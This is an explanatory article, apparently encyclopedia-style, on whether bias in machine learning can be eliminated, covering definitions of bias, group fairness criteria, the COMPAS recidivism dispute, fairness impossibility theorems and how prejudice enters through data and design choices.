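# Can Bias in Machine Learning Be Fully Eliminated, and How Can Justice Guide Development?

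## What bias, fairness and justice mean in machine learning

Machine learning is a way of making software that derives its rules from records of past cases instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Banks use the resulting models to judge loan applications, universities to predict which students will struggle, and public agencies to decide which families a social worker should visit. Bias here usually means that a model treats some groups of people systematically worse than others. Face recognition, for instance, has worked less well on women and on people with darker skin. Researchers and regulators disagree about whether anyone can remove such bias completely, and about what justice requires of developers if nobody can. Part of the disagreement comes from the terms themselves, because "bias" has at least four meanings in the field, "fairness" has dozens of mathematical definitions,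 and "justice" appears in most ethics guidelines with little instruction on how to apply it.

### From past cases to decisions

Suppose a city runs a training scheme and wants to admit the applicants who are likely to finish it. It holds records on earlier trainees. Each record contains features, such as age, schooling and previous jobs, and a label, which is the recorded outcome: 1 for a person who completed the scheme, 0 for a person who dropped out. Training a model means searching for a function f that turns the features x into a number close to the label y. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, a survey of the term's many uses, give the most common measure of how badly a candidate function fits N records:

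L(f) = (f(x₁) − y₁)² + (f(x₂) − y₂)² + … + (f(x_N) − y_N)²

If f gives 0.8 to a trainee who completed, that record adds 0.04 to the total. If the trainee dropped out, the record adds 0.64. Training searches for the function with the smallest total.

The trained model gives each new applicant a score. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023), the field's standard textbook, explains what such scores mean in its chapter *Classification*. Ideally, the score is the share of people with the same features who have the outcome, so a score of 0.7 means that seven in ten such applicants complete. This share describes the group and does not establish whether any one applicant will complete.

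To turn scores into decisions, somebody has to pick a threshold and admit everyone above it. If wasting a place is exactly as bad for the city as wrongly refusing an applicant, the best threshold is 0.5. If wasting a place is worse, the threshold should be higher. People have to decide how much each mistake matters, because this can't be determined from the records.

### Four senses of "bias"

In *Algorithmic bias*, Fazelpour and Danks (2021) define bias neutrally as a systematic deviation from some norm or standard. Whether a model is biased can therefore depend on which standard is used, and showing that a given deviation wrongs anybody requires a further argument.

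Bias is statistical error when the standard is the truth about a population. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes this bias from random error, which distorts single results but balances out on average. A university that surveys students' needs only at its counselling service will get a systematically distorted picture, however many forms it collects. Better sampling and measurement reduce this kind of bias, and eliminating it is at least a coherent technical goal, but achieving that goal may not help the people concerned. Fazelpour and Danks imagine a university where racism holds minority students back. An accurate model of its records will predict less success for those students, and using those predictions to allocate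 places or money will hold them back further.

Bias can also mean prejudice in people. Curto and Comim (2023), in *Fairness*, follow the psychologist Gordon Allport, who described prejudices as overgeneralised and therefore mistaken beliefs that lead to favour or disfavour. Prejudice gets into software when, for example, the people who label training records mark down applicants of one sex. Eliminating prejudice would mean changing how people think. Curto and Comim hold that people can question their prejudices once they are aware of them. Schwartz and colleagues are less hopeful, because most such biases are implicit and awareness does not guarantee control.

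News reports generally use "bias" in a third sense, to mean a wrongful disparity between groups. Not every disparity is wrongful, and few people object to a minimum driving age. Curto and Comim reserve the word "wrongful" for treatment that demeans people by denying their equal moral worth. US courts use two other tests: disparate treatment, where a decision-maker treats someone less favourably because of a trait such as race or sex, and disparate impact, where a neutral-looking policy disproportionately harms a group. Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science records the objection that calling such disparities "bias" makes racism or misogyny sound abstract and accidental. Whether anyone can eliminate bias in this sense depends on which disparities count as wrongful and how one measures them, and most of the dispute about elimination concerns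 these two questions.

The last sense, inductive bias, is not a criticism. Infinitely many functions fit any set of records perfectly, but most of them memorise the records and fail on new cases. A learning program therefore has to favour some functions over others, for instance by considering only straight lines. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell called this preference "bias" in a 1980 paper on why learners need it. A model with too little of it fits the noise in its data, and one with too much misses the pattern. Developers cannot remove inductive bias without making learning impossible, but they can choose it well. *How to Shift Bias*, a study of how inductive bias relates to statistical error, concludes that a strong and correct inductive bias minimises statistical bias, while a strong and incorrect one maximises it.

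Two people can give opposite answers to "can bias be eliminated?" and both be right if they mean different things by "bias". When Schwartz and colleagues write that zero risk of bias is not possible, they mean bias from institutions, data and human judgement together. A bank that reports having closed the gap between men's and women's approval rates doesn't contradict them, because it has removed only one disparity on one measure.

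### Measuring errors in one group

Measuring a disparity requires a few rates. Suppose 1,000 people in group A apply to the training scheme, and 500 of them would complete it if admitted. The group's base rate, the share who would complete the scheme, is 50%. The model admits 400 of those 500 (true positives) and turns away the other 100 (false negatives). Of the 500 who would not complete the scheme, it admits 100 (false positives) and turns away 400 (true negatives).

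| Rate | How to compute it | Group A |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | admitted ÷ all applicants | 500 ÷ 1,000 = 50% |
| True positive rate | admitted completers ÷ all who would complete | 400 ÷ 500 = 80% |
| False negative rate | refused completers ÷ all who would complete | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% |
| False positive rate | admitted non-completers ÷ all who would not complete | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% |
| Positive predictive value | admitted completers ÷ all admitted | 400 ÷ 500 = 80% |

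Even specialists mix up the denominators of these rates. The entry *Algorithmic Fairness* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the false positive rate as a share of everyone predicted to have the trait, but that share is a different quantity, equal to one minus the positive predictive value. In group A both happen to be 20%, because the model admits exactly as many people as would not complete. In real data, a group can have a higher false positive rate than another group but a lower share of false positives among those predicted to have the trait.

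Whether a "positive" prediction is good or bad for the individual also depends on the task. In admissions or hiring, a positive decision benefits the applicant, and a false negative denies someone a chance. In predicting crime or loan default, the positive is the bad outcome, so a false positive harms the individual.

### Three families of group criteria

Barocas and colleagues sort the many published fairness criteria into three families. Each family requires some quantity to be equal across groups, such as the applicants in group A and a second group, B.

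Equal selection rates, also known as demographic parity or independence, require that

P(admitted | group A) = P(admitted | group B).

Under demographic parity, a model that admits half of group A must also admit half of group B. This appeals to people who think all groups have an equal claim to the places. US enforcement agencies apply a looser version in employment, where they generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. But the criterion doesn't restrict which members of each group the model selects. A company could hire carefully from one group and carelessly from another at the same rate, and the carelessly chosen group would then acquire a poor track record.

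Equal error rates, also known as equalized odds or separation, compare people with the same outcome:

P(admitted | would complete, group A) = P(admitted | would complete, group B), and likewise for those who would not complete.

Group B would need a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. Supporters of this criterion argue that it shows who is harmed by the model's mistakes. Critics answer that when base rates differ, even the most accurate predictor possible will usually have unequal error rates, so forcing them to be equal makes predictions worse than necessary for at least one group. Equal error rates also mean little if the label "completed" partly records who could afford childcare. Barocas and colleagues suggest that it may be right to suspend the use of such models where people cannot agree on an adequate label.

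The remaining family, sufficiency, requires a score or decision to carry the same information in every group. Calibration within groups is the version for scores:

P(would complete | score r, group A) = P(would complete | score r, group B) = r.

Predictive parity is a version of calibration for yes-or-no decisions. It requires equal positive predictive values across groups, so 80% of the people admitted from group B would have to complete. An official who relies on such a model can read its output without asking which group a person belongs to. Ordinary training often produces calibrated scores, provided the model can infer group membership from the features. Barocas and colleagues trained a standard model to predict income from US census data for California, Texas and Florida, and its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. Developers may therefore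 achieve calibration without changing how they work.

### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 two of these families came into public conflict over COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. COMPAS does not use race as an input. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Journalists at ProPublica obtained the scores and matched them to later arrest records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports results for 7,214 defendants with two years of follow-up, counting any score of 5 or more as "higher risk".

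| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk (selection rate) | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher-risk. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to have been rated low-risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

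Northpointe replied that a higher-risk rating was about equally predictive for both groups, and that unequal error rates naturally result from applying an unbiased scoring rule to groups with different distributions of scores. ProPublica accepted the statistical point but denied that it settled the matter. Andrew Gelman, a statistician the journalists consulted, said the same scores might be unbiased from the judge's standpoint but biased from the defendant's. Northpointe was in effect defending predictive parity, while ProPublica was demanding equal error rates. Computer scientists soon proved that no imperfect tool can satisfy both when the groups' base rates differ.

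The direction of the racial disparity depends on the denominator. Of the 1,795 Black defendants who were not arrested again, 805 had been rated higher risk, which gives ProPublica's false positive rate of 45%. Dividing the same 805 by the 2,174 Black defendants rated higher risk gives 37%, which is lower than the 41% for white defendants. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica mistakenly described the 45% as a share of higher-risk defendants.

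*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing error that raised the two-year reoffending rate in the dataset from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorts the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the finding that started the argument still holds.

*50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) recounts a similar argument among researchers in educational and employment testing after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. By 1976, these researchers had proposed criteria identical to equal error rates and predictive parity, and had shown that some fairness criteria are incompatible. The work largely stopped by the end of the 1970s, with no agreement on which criterion to prefer.

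### The principle of justice and the lifecycle

The COMPAS figures show how the errors were distributed, but not whether that distribution was unjust. Organisations that write ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to provide a standard for judging this. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, examined 84 such documents from governments, companies and institutes and found that they converged on a handful of principles. Curto and Comim list five: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy. The principle of justice requires systems to be fair and not to discriminate wrongfully.

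Hardly anyone objects to that principle, which its critics see as the problem. Jobin and colleagues found substantial divergence on how to put the principles into practice. Curto and Comim report a common view that the principles are appropriate but too abstract, and cite a survey in which 79% of technology workers wanted practical resources to help with ethical questions. Their examples show how two developers could cite the same guideline but build recruiting tools that would select different people. A developer who follows John Rawls's theory of distributive justice might give priority to applicants from poorer areas, while one who thinks justice is owed to social groups as such might favour members of groups that face discrimination.

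To apply the principle, developers need to know when in a project they are making choices that bear on it. Engineers describe a project as a lifecycle, and Curto and Comim name its stages as design, building, testing, deployment and monitoring. Schwartz and colleagues add an earlier stage, pre-design, and stress that teams repeat the stages. For the training scheme, the sequence would be roughly as follows.

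1. Pre-design: the city decides what problem it has, who gets a say, and whether a model is the right answer to it.
2. Design: the team chooses what to predict (completion, or a job a year later), which records to learn from and which features to include.
3. Building: the team trains the model and sets a threshold.
4. Testing: the team computes the rates above for each group and decides which gaps it will accept.
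5. Deployment: staff start to use the scores, and may follow, override or misread them.
6. Monitoring: the city checks results as the applicants and the job market change, and then revises the model or withdraws it.

Most of the fairness criteria apply only at the fourth stage, when the label and the data are already in place. Curto and Comim want the discussion of fairness to begin at the first stage, and their Stakeholders' Agreement on Fairness (SAF) process lets the people a system would affect conclude that it should not be built.

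## The view that arithmetic rules out a bias-free model

The most direct argument that nobody can remove bias completely is mathematical. When two groups have different base rates and a model makes mistakes, the model will almost always fail at least one of the standard fairness criteria, however careful its developers are. Simple counting with a second group of applicants to the city's training scheme is enough to show the core of the argument.

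### Two groups with different base rates

Suppose 1,000 people in group B apply alongside the 1,000 in group A, but only 200 in B would complete the scheme. The base rate is 20% in B and 50% in A. The city first asks for equal error rates, so the model admits 80% of the completers and 20% of the non-completers in each group. In B, that means 160 completers and 160 non-completers. Half of the people admitted from B will drop out, compared with a fifth from A. Staff who notice this have a reason to take an admission from B less seriously.

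The city asks instead for predictive parity, so that 80% of the people admitted from each group would complete. If the model still admits 160 completers from B, it can admit only 40 of B's 800 non-completers, or 5%. An applicant who would drop out now has a 20% chance of admission if they belong to group A and a 5% chance if they belong to group B.

| | Group A | Group B, equal error rates | Group B, predictive parity |
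|---|---|---|---|
| Completers admitted | 400 of 500 | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Non-completers admitted | 100 of 500 | 160 of 800 | 40 of 800 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% | 20% |
| Correct decisions | 80% | 80% | 92% |

Raising group B's threshold would not move the city from the middle column to the last, because it would also turn away some completers. The last column requires a model that better distinguishes B's completers from its non-completers.

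Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, expressed the constraint behind these figures as an identity. Write p for a group's base rate, TPR and FPR for its true and false positive rates, and PPV for its positive predictive value. In a group of n people, the model admits TPR × p × n completers and FPR × (1 − p) × n non-completers. Since PPV is the completers' share of everyone admitted, the ratio of non-completers to completers among the people admitted is (1 − PPV) / PPV. Therefore

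[FPR × (1 − p)] / [TPR × p] = (1 − PPV) / PPV,

and rearranging gives

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR.

For group A, the right-hand side is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. For group B, it is 0.25 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.20 under equal error rates and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 under predictive parity. All three results match the table.

If two groups have the same predictive value and the same true positive rate, each group's false positive rate must be proportional to p / (1 − p), where p is the group's base rate. This factor is four times as large in A as in B. In the COMPAS data, where the base rates are 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, it is about 1.6 times as large for Black defendants. Chouldechova concluded that the gap in error rates was not a coincidence, and that no choice of threshold could remove it while predictive parity held.

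Developers can still choose which of the three quantities to leave unequal. Chouldechova warns that some choices have serious drawbacks. If the city wanted a predictive value of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% in both groups, it would have to cut group A's true positive rate to 20%, turning away 400 of its 500 completers. Equalising the false positive rates in the COMPAS data while keeping predictive parity would mean missing around 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended. Chouldechova suggests that letting the predictive values differ may be better in at least some cases, and that developers can do this by setting a separate threshold for each group.

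The identity still allows a model to satisfy predictive parity and equal error rates together if it admits only people who are certain to complete. Such a model has a false positive rate of zero and a predictive value of 100% in every group, and its false negative rates are equal if it misses the same share of completers in each group, say half. Few real prediction tasks contain enough certain cases for this to help.

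### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. Their three conditions are calibration within groups and two balance conditions:

- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

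The two balance conditions extend the idea of equal error rates to scores. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if the data allow perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates. With perfect prediction, everyone correctly scores 0 or 1, so there are no errors. With equal base rates, a developer can meet all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as a score, but this doesn't distinguish between people. More informative scores may also meet the conditions when base rates are equal.

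The proof is short. Let x be the average score of non-completers and y the average score of completers. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes the scores in each group add up to its number of completers, since 100 people who each score 0.7 contribute 70 points and include 70 completers. For the training scheme this gives two equations:

Group A: 500x + 500y = 500
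Group B: 800x + 200y = 200

Dividing the first equation by 500 and the second by 200 gives x + y = 1 and 4x + y = 1. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every non-completer must score 0 and every completer must score 1. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same, and they would have many other solutions.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come very close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. How closely real systems can meet the conditions, given their error rates, is an empirical question.

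Their theorem concerns calibration and equal error rates, but equal selection rates conflict with each of these too. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove all three conflicts from the law of total expectation, which states that a group's average is the weighted average of its parts. For yes-or-no decisions, the law becomes

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

If both groups have the same error rates, subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves

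gap in selection rates = gap in base rates × (TPR − FPR).

In the example, the gap is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, the difference between selection rates of 50% and 32%. To close it while the base rates differ, the city would need TPR to equal FPR. It would then admit completers and non-completers at the same rate, so its selections would be no better than a lottery at identifying completers.

Equal selection rates and calibration conflict even more sharply. Calibrated scores must average 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B, so the two groups cannot have the same distribution of scores, and even a useless score cannot meet both criteria. The law also reproduces Kleinberg and colleagues' result that only a perfect score meets both calibration and equal error rates.

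### A budget for unfairness

A developer who cannot bring every disparity to zero needs to know how far from zero they must be. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, answer this for globally calibrated scores, meaning scores that are accurate on average when one ignores group membership. They measure two kinds of disparity. Miscalibration is the difference in outcomes between members of A and B who have the same score. Error imbalance is the difference in average scores between members of A and B who have the same outcome. Elzayn and Goldin add up each kind, giving more weight to scores and outcomes that are common and that include many people from both groups. They then prove that, for yes-or-no outcomes,

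miscalibration + error imbalance = mean squared error × [P(group A | completes) − P(group A | does not complete)].

They call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget". It depends on how inaccurate the score is and how differently the groups are spread between the two outcomes. If the score has no miscalibration and no error imbalance, the budget must be zero, which requires perfect prediction or equal base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem is therefore a special case.

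In the training scheme, group A makes up 71.4% of completers (500 of 700) and 38.5% of non-completers (500 of 1,300), a gap of about 0.330. To apply the identity to decisions, Elzayn and Goldin treat each decision as a score equal to the share of completers among everyone who received it. Under equal error rates, 560 of the 820 people admitted and 140 of the 1,180 people refused would complete, so the scores are 0.683 and 0.119. Under predictive parity, they are 0.800 and 0.108.

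| | Equal error rates | Predictive parity |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.1505 | 0.1185 |
| Total budget | 0.0496 | 0.0391 |
| Part due to miscalibration | 0.0496 | 0.0231 |
| Part due to error imbalance | 0 | 0.0160 |

The budget is smaller under predictive parity because the predictive-parity model is more accurate in group B, where it makes 80 mistakes instead of 200. Some miscalibration remains because predictive parity covers only the people the model admits. Among those it rejects, 20% in group A would have completed, compared with 5% in group B.

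Elzayn and Goldin argue that for yes-or-no outcomes, fairness and accuracy go together overall, because a more accurate score has less total disparity. Developers often assume instead that they have to give up accuracy to make a model fairer. Changing a score without changing its accuracy can only shift disparity from one kind to another, and reducing its accuracy increases the total.

The budget is a sum of positive and negative terms, so a disparity against group A at one score can cancel a disparity against group B at another. A model with a small budget may therefore still treat many people unequally. Elzayn and Goldin acknowledge that this cancellation is a property of the formula and does not justify such a model. A regulator who cares about the largest single gap would have to measure that gap directly.

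Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on the COMPAS data by training four kinds of model and gradually adding features. The measured disparities closely followed the formula. Since the formula is a proven identity, this mainly confirms that their estimates work on samples of ordinary size. Their second experiment, which is more useful to developers, ran the fairness methods in two open-source toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. Methods that reduced one kind of disparity tended to increase the other. The methods also tended to reduce accuracy, so the total grew. As the researchers increased the penalty on a model for error imbalance, the imbalance fell, but miscalibration and the total both rose. Penalising only the imbalance among people who reoffended reversed the direction of the imbalance among those who did not. Tests on data about income, credit and bank marketing showed broadly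 the same trade-off between the two kinds of disparity.

The conflict is weaker when the outcome is a quantity instead of a yes or no. In an example from Elzayn and Goldin, adapted here to the training scheme, trainees finish with marks spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model has information only on whether a trainee will land in the upper or lower half. It predicts 0.75 for the upper half and 0.25 for the lower. Group A makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower, and within each half the two groups have the same spread of marks. Average marks differ greatly between the groups, at 0.7 and 0.3 if they are the same size, and the predictions are inexact. Yet in both groups, people with the same prediction have the same average mark, and people with the same mark receive the same prediction.

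The example is artificial because the model always places trainees in the correct half. Elzayn and Goldin prove that the conflict returns when a group's share of the population rises or falls steadily with the outcome and the predictions do not exaggerate differences between people's outcomes. Many regression tasks may meet both conditions. Still, the example shows that the theorem depends on the form of the outcome and does not automatically cover predictions of income, waiting time or medical cost.

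### Why no checklist is complete

The conflicts described so far are between particular criteria. Smola and Smola make the broader claim that satisfying a finite list of criteria never certifies that a model is fair, even if the criteria are compatible and the groups have equal base rates.

Their proof starts from the fact that many criteria compare an average in one group with the same average in another. A selection rate, for instance, is the average of a quantity that is 1 for each person admitted and 0 for everyone else. Smola and Smola represent the difference between two groups' data as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion is a direction in that space, and the groups satisfy it when the arrow has no length in that direction. A list of m criteria covers at most m dimensions. If the groups satisfy every criterion on the list but the arrow still has some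 length, it must point in a direction the list doesn't cover, and the groups will fail a criterion based on that direction. For example, two groups may have the same average age and the same average schooling, but one may contain more people who are both young and highly educated.

Adding well-chosen criteria shortens the remaining arrow. The best criteria are the directions in which the combined data vary most. Once the groups satisfy the best m of them, the remaining arrow's length is at most 2 × √λ, where λ is the variance of the data in the next-best direction. This limit shrinks as criteria are added, but no finite number of them brings it to zero for the rich data that Smola and Smola have in mind.

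An infinite list can do so. For example, equal selection rates at every possible threshold guarantee that the two groups have the same distribution of scores. Smola and Smola show that each of the three familiar families of criteria can be certified by its own complete list. A developer who demands two of these lists faces the conflicts described above.

Smola and Smola measured how much difference between groups their best criteria leave in three datasets: Adult Income, a US census sample (men and women); COMPAS (Black and white defendants); and more recent census data from California (white and non-white respondents). They needed 12 criteria on Adult Income, 30 on the California data and two on COMPAS to leave only 10% of the squared difference. After those two, the remaining difference on COMPAS was too small to distinguish from sampling noise. The COMPAS file has only 5,278 people, which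 makes small differences harder to detect, but the result suggests that the criterion that always remains unmet may sometimes matter little in practice.

The best criteria are mathematical constructions that no auditor would think to use, so Smola and Smola also tried an ordinary list of criteria, requiring the groups to have equal averages for every input feature. They matched the groups until all these averages agreed exactly. A statistical test could still tell the groups apart in all three datasets, so an auditor who had checked every average would have missed a real difference.

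These experiments compare the people in the data but don't measure how a model treats them. The two criteria that account for nearly all of the difference between Black and white defendants concern features such as age and criminal record. They don't narrow the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates.

### Features that hide the group

If disparities come from differences in the data, developers might try to remove those differences before training. In fair representation learning, a program called an encoder rewrites each person's record so that the new features reveal as little as possible about group membership. Developers hope that any model trained on the new features will be fair.

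Smola and Smola prove that this hope fails when base rates differ. They require the new features to have the same distribution in both groups, overall and also among people with the same outcome. Features that meet both requirements carry no information about the outcome. The reason is the one that set equal selection rates against equal error rates, with features in place of decisions. For approximately fair features they prove a bound, which for yes-or-no decisions reads

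TPR − FPR ≤ (gap in selection rates + larger gap in error rates) ÷ gap in base rates.

The left-hand side measures how well the decisions separate completers from non-completers. The city's rule with equal error rates meets the bound exactly, since 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and (0.18 + 0) ÷ 0.3 = 0.6. Halving the permitted disparity to 0.09 would halve the maximum separation to 0.3. The city could reach this new limit by refusing a random half of the applicants and applying its rule to the rest. This would lower the true positive rate to 40% and the false positive rate to 10%, but few people would regard it as progress towards justice.

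The theorem applies to developers who want equality both overall and within each outcome. A developer who wants only equal selection rates can keep much of the predictive information, for instance by admitting the highest-scoring 30% of each group. The theorem therefore rules out features that make every later model fair by every standard, but not features that serve one chosen standard.

In the experiments, Smola and Smola trained three kinds of encoder with many settings. All the results fell within the bound, as the algebra guarantees, but most fell well short of it, so the encoders allowed more disparity than necessary for the information they kept. Smola and Smola then computed the best possible decisions directly, using a separate, partly random threshold for each group. Across ten random splits of each dataset, enforcing equal error rates lowered TPR − FPR only in the group that was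 easier to predict. On COMPAS, the best achievable value was 0.369 in one group and 0.306 in the other, and the rule with equal error rates achieved 0.306 in both.

### When one group is harder to predict

Equal base rates would remove the conflict between criteria, but enforcing a single criterion could still raise the overall error rate. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, considers tasks in which even the best possible rule makes mistakes about some subgroup. Suppose groups A and B are the same size and their lowest achievable error rates are 5% and 20%, so the best overall rate is 12.5%. A developer who insists on equal error rates has to raise A's to 20%, which raises the overall rate to 20% and makes nobody in B better off. This conflict between one criterion and overall accuracy can occur whatever the base rates are.

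Than proves the same bound for cases where the limit comes from the type of model, for example one too simple to capture the patterns in group B. Developers can ease this limit by choosing a richer model or collecting more informative features.

A further theorem in the paper, on learning from limited data, concerns the ratio of the error rate outside a subgroup to the error rate inside it. It proves that for any learning method there are tasks on which the expected ratio is at least 1/4. Equal error rates give a ratio of 1, which also satisfies this bound. Small groups are often harder to learn about, but the theorem doesn't support Than's conclusion that disparity is unavoidable even when the records contain no errors.

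### From the theorems to "bias is inevitable"

These proofs show that every model is biased only if we assume that a model is biased whenever it fails any of the criteria, and no theorem establishes that assumption. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude more cautiously that, outside the special cases, any set of risk scores is open in principle to "natural criticisms on the grounds of bias". Someone who believes that fairness requires only calibration can accept the proof and still hold that a calibrated model is unbiased. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Ben Green and Lily Hu object more sharply, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that calling an incompatibility of statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory".

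A gap in error rates can do harm even if some gap was unavoidable. Chouldechova shows how differences in error rates can lead to differences in punishment. Suppose a court adds 12 months to the sentence of everyone with a high-risk rating. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between two groups is 12 months times the difference in their false positive rates. With the rates ProPublica found for COMPAS, Black defendants in this group would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants. The identity explains why the false positive rates differ, but the court still chooses how much a high score adds to a sentence.

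The checklist theorem relies on a more demanding premise, that any difference between two groups' data is potentially unfair. A model could therefore fail simply because applicants in one group are older on average. Smola and Smola accept that whether a difference matters depends on the application. They also note that developers can fully check a limited class of criteria. A regulator who decides that six rates matter can verify all six, and the theorem is no reason to doubt the result. It does undermine the further claim that a model which passes the six tests has no other disparities worth looking for. The theorem does not cover causal definitions of fairness or definitions that compare individuals.

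The theorems for decisions and scores take base rates as given, an assumption Penn and Patty (2026) question in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*. People sometimes change their behaviour because they expect a system to classify them. A taxpayer who expects an audit may file more honestly, and an applicant who expects a reward for preparation may prepare more. Penn and Patty construct a two-step policy. The institution first equalises the error rates by randomly altering some of the model's outputs. It then adjusts each group's stakes, such as the size of a fine or benefit, until both groups behave alike. The base rates become equal, so predictive parity and equal error rates can hold together.

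The drawback is that the same decision may have different consequences for different people. In the training scheme, an admitted applicant from group B might receive a larger grant than one from group A. Penn and Patty note that means-tested benefits and income-scaled fines already work similarly, though they take no position on when such treatment is justified. Their result is a proof about a model of behaviour and has not been tested in the field. It can help only where people can change the outcome being predicted. A patient, for example, cannot avoid an inherited disease in response to a hospital's new incentives. The proof still shows that unequal base rates sometimes result from policy, which a government can change.

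The theorems also give the city no reason to replace its model with caseworkers. Kleinberg and colleagues' proof holds however the scores are produced, so it covers human judgement as fully as software. A caseworker who assesses the same 2,000 applicants imperfectly will also produce unequal error rates or judgements that mean different things in different groups. These disparities would probably be harder to measure, because caseworkers seldom record a numerical score for every applicant.

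Finally, the base rates in these calculations come from records that may be wrong. Chouldechova treats a new arrest as a new offence, but cites FBI figures showing that US police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders more often in one group than in another, part of the gap between 51% and 39% may reflect policing rather than behaviour. The identity would still hold for the recorded figures, but error rates that are equal in the records could be unequal among the people who actually reoffended.

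## The view that bias enters through people, labels and design choices

The impossibility theorems take a system's records as given. Another argument that bias is permanent starts with the people who make the records and build the models. It would apply even if two groups had the same base rate, but it relies on psychology and history instead of proof.

### The argument from prejudice

Curto and Comim reason roughly as follows.

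1. People learn by sorting what they meet into categories and generalising from experience.
2. Some of these generalisations go too far, and become prejudices in Allport's sense.
3. A prejudice that many people in a culture share is a stereotype. They pass it on through language, which reinforces it.
4. Developers belong to such cultures, and so do the people whose texts, ratings and decisions serve as training data.
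5. Nobody can therefore remove bias completely. Teams should manage it instead, in their data, their algorithms and their own working practices.

Good evidence shows that language carries stereotypes into software. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) describes research on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers that a program learns from large collections of text. Embeddings learned from a particular decade's text reflect that decade's stereotypes about women and ethnic minorities. These embeddings associate "nurse" with words for women and "engineer" with words for men. A developer who uses them to build a translation tool can pass the stereotypes on without believing any of them.

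The argument is weakest where it draws its conclusion. If people are always prejudiced, their prejudice will probably reach a system's data, but some check may still catch it. A model is also easier to check than a person. The city could run its training-scheme model on 2,000 applications, change the recorded sex on every form, run it again and count the decisions that changed. It could also compute error rates for each group and move a threshold, and the new threshold would apply to every later applicant. No manager can do this with a caseworker, who remembers the first reading of a file and may not know why they refused someone.

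Checking for bias is also limited because people choose what to check. A team looks for disparities between the groups it has thought of, and measures them against labels that other people recorded. If everyone involved shares a prejudice, they may all overlook its effects. The argument therefore supports the weaker conclusion that no team can be certain it has found every wrongful bias. It doesn't show that any particular bias must remain. The weaker conclusion is enough to support Curto and Comim's practical advice to keep reviewing a system with the people it affects.

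Bias can also enter when nobody is prejudiced. Pulse oximeters estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* reports that their accuracy varies between racial groups because of differences in skin characteristics. A model trained on these readings will inherit the error, so even a team free of prejudice would need to check its data.

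### Why learners need assumptions

Tom Mitchell's 1980 paper on inductive bias seems to offer a shorter argument for the same conclusion, that learning requires bias and so no learning system can be free of it. Suppose the city records three yes-or-no facts about each trainee: whether they finished school, have worked before and live near the training centre. These facts distinguish eight kinds of applicant. If the records cover six kinds, and everyone of the same kind had the same outcome, then four rules fit all the records, because each of the two unseen kinds could either complete the training or drop out. For each unseen kind, two of the rules predict completion and two predict dropping out. A learner with no preference among the rules can only repeat its records. To predict anything new, it has to favour some rules over others, such as those that use the fewest facts.

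The reasoning is sound, but unless "bias" changes its meaning halfway through, the argument doesn't show that wrongful bias is unavoidable. Curto and Comim's first two steps need similar care, because although people have to generalise, they don't have to make any particular overgeneralisation.

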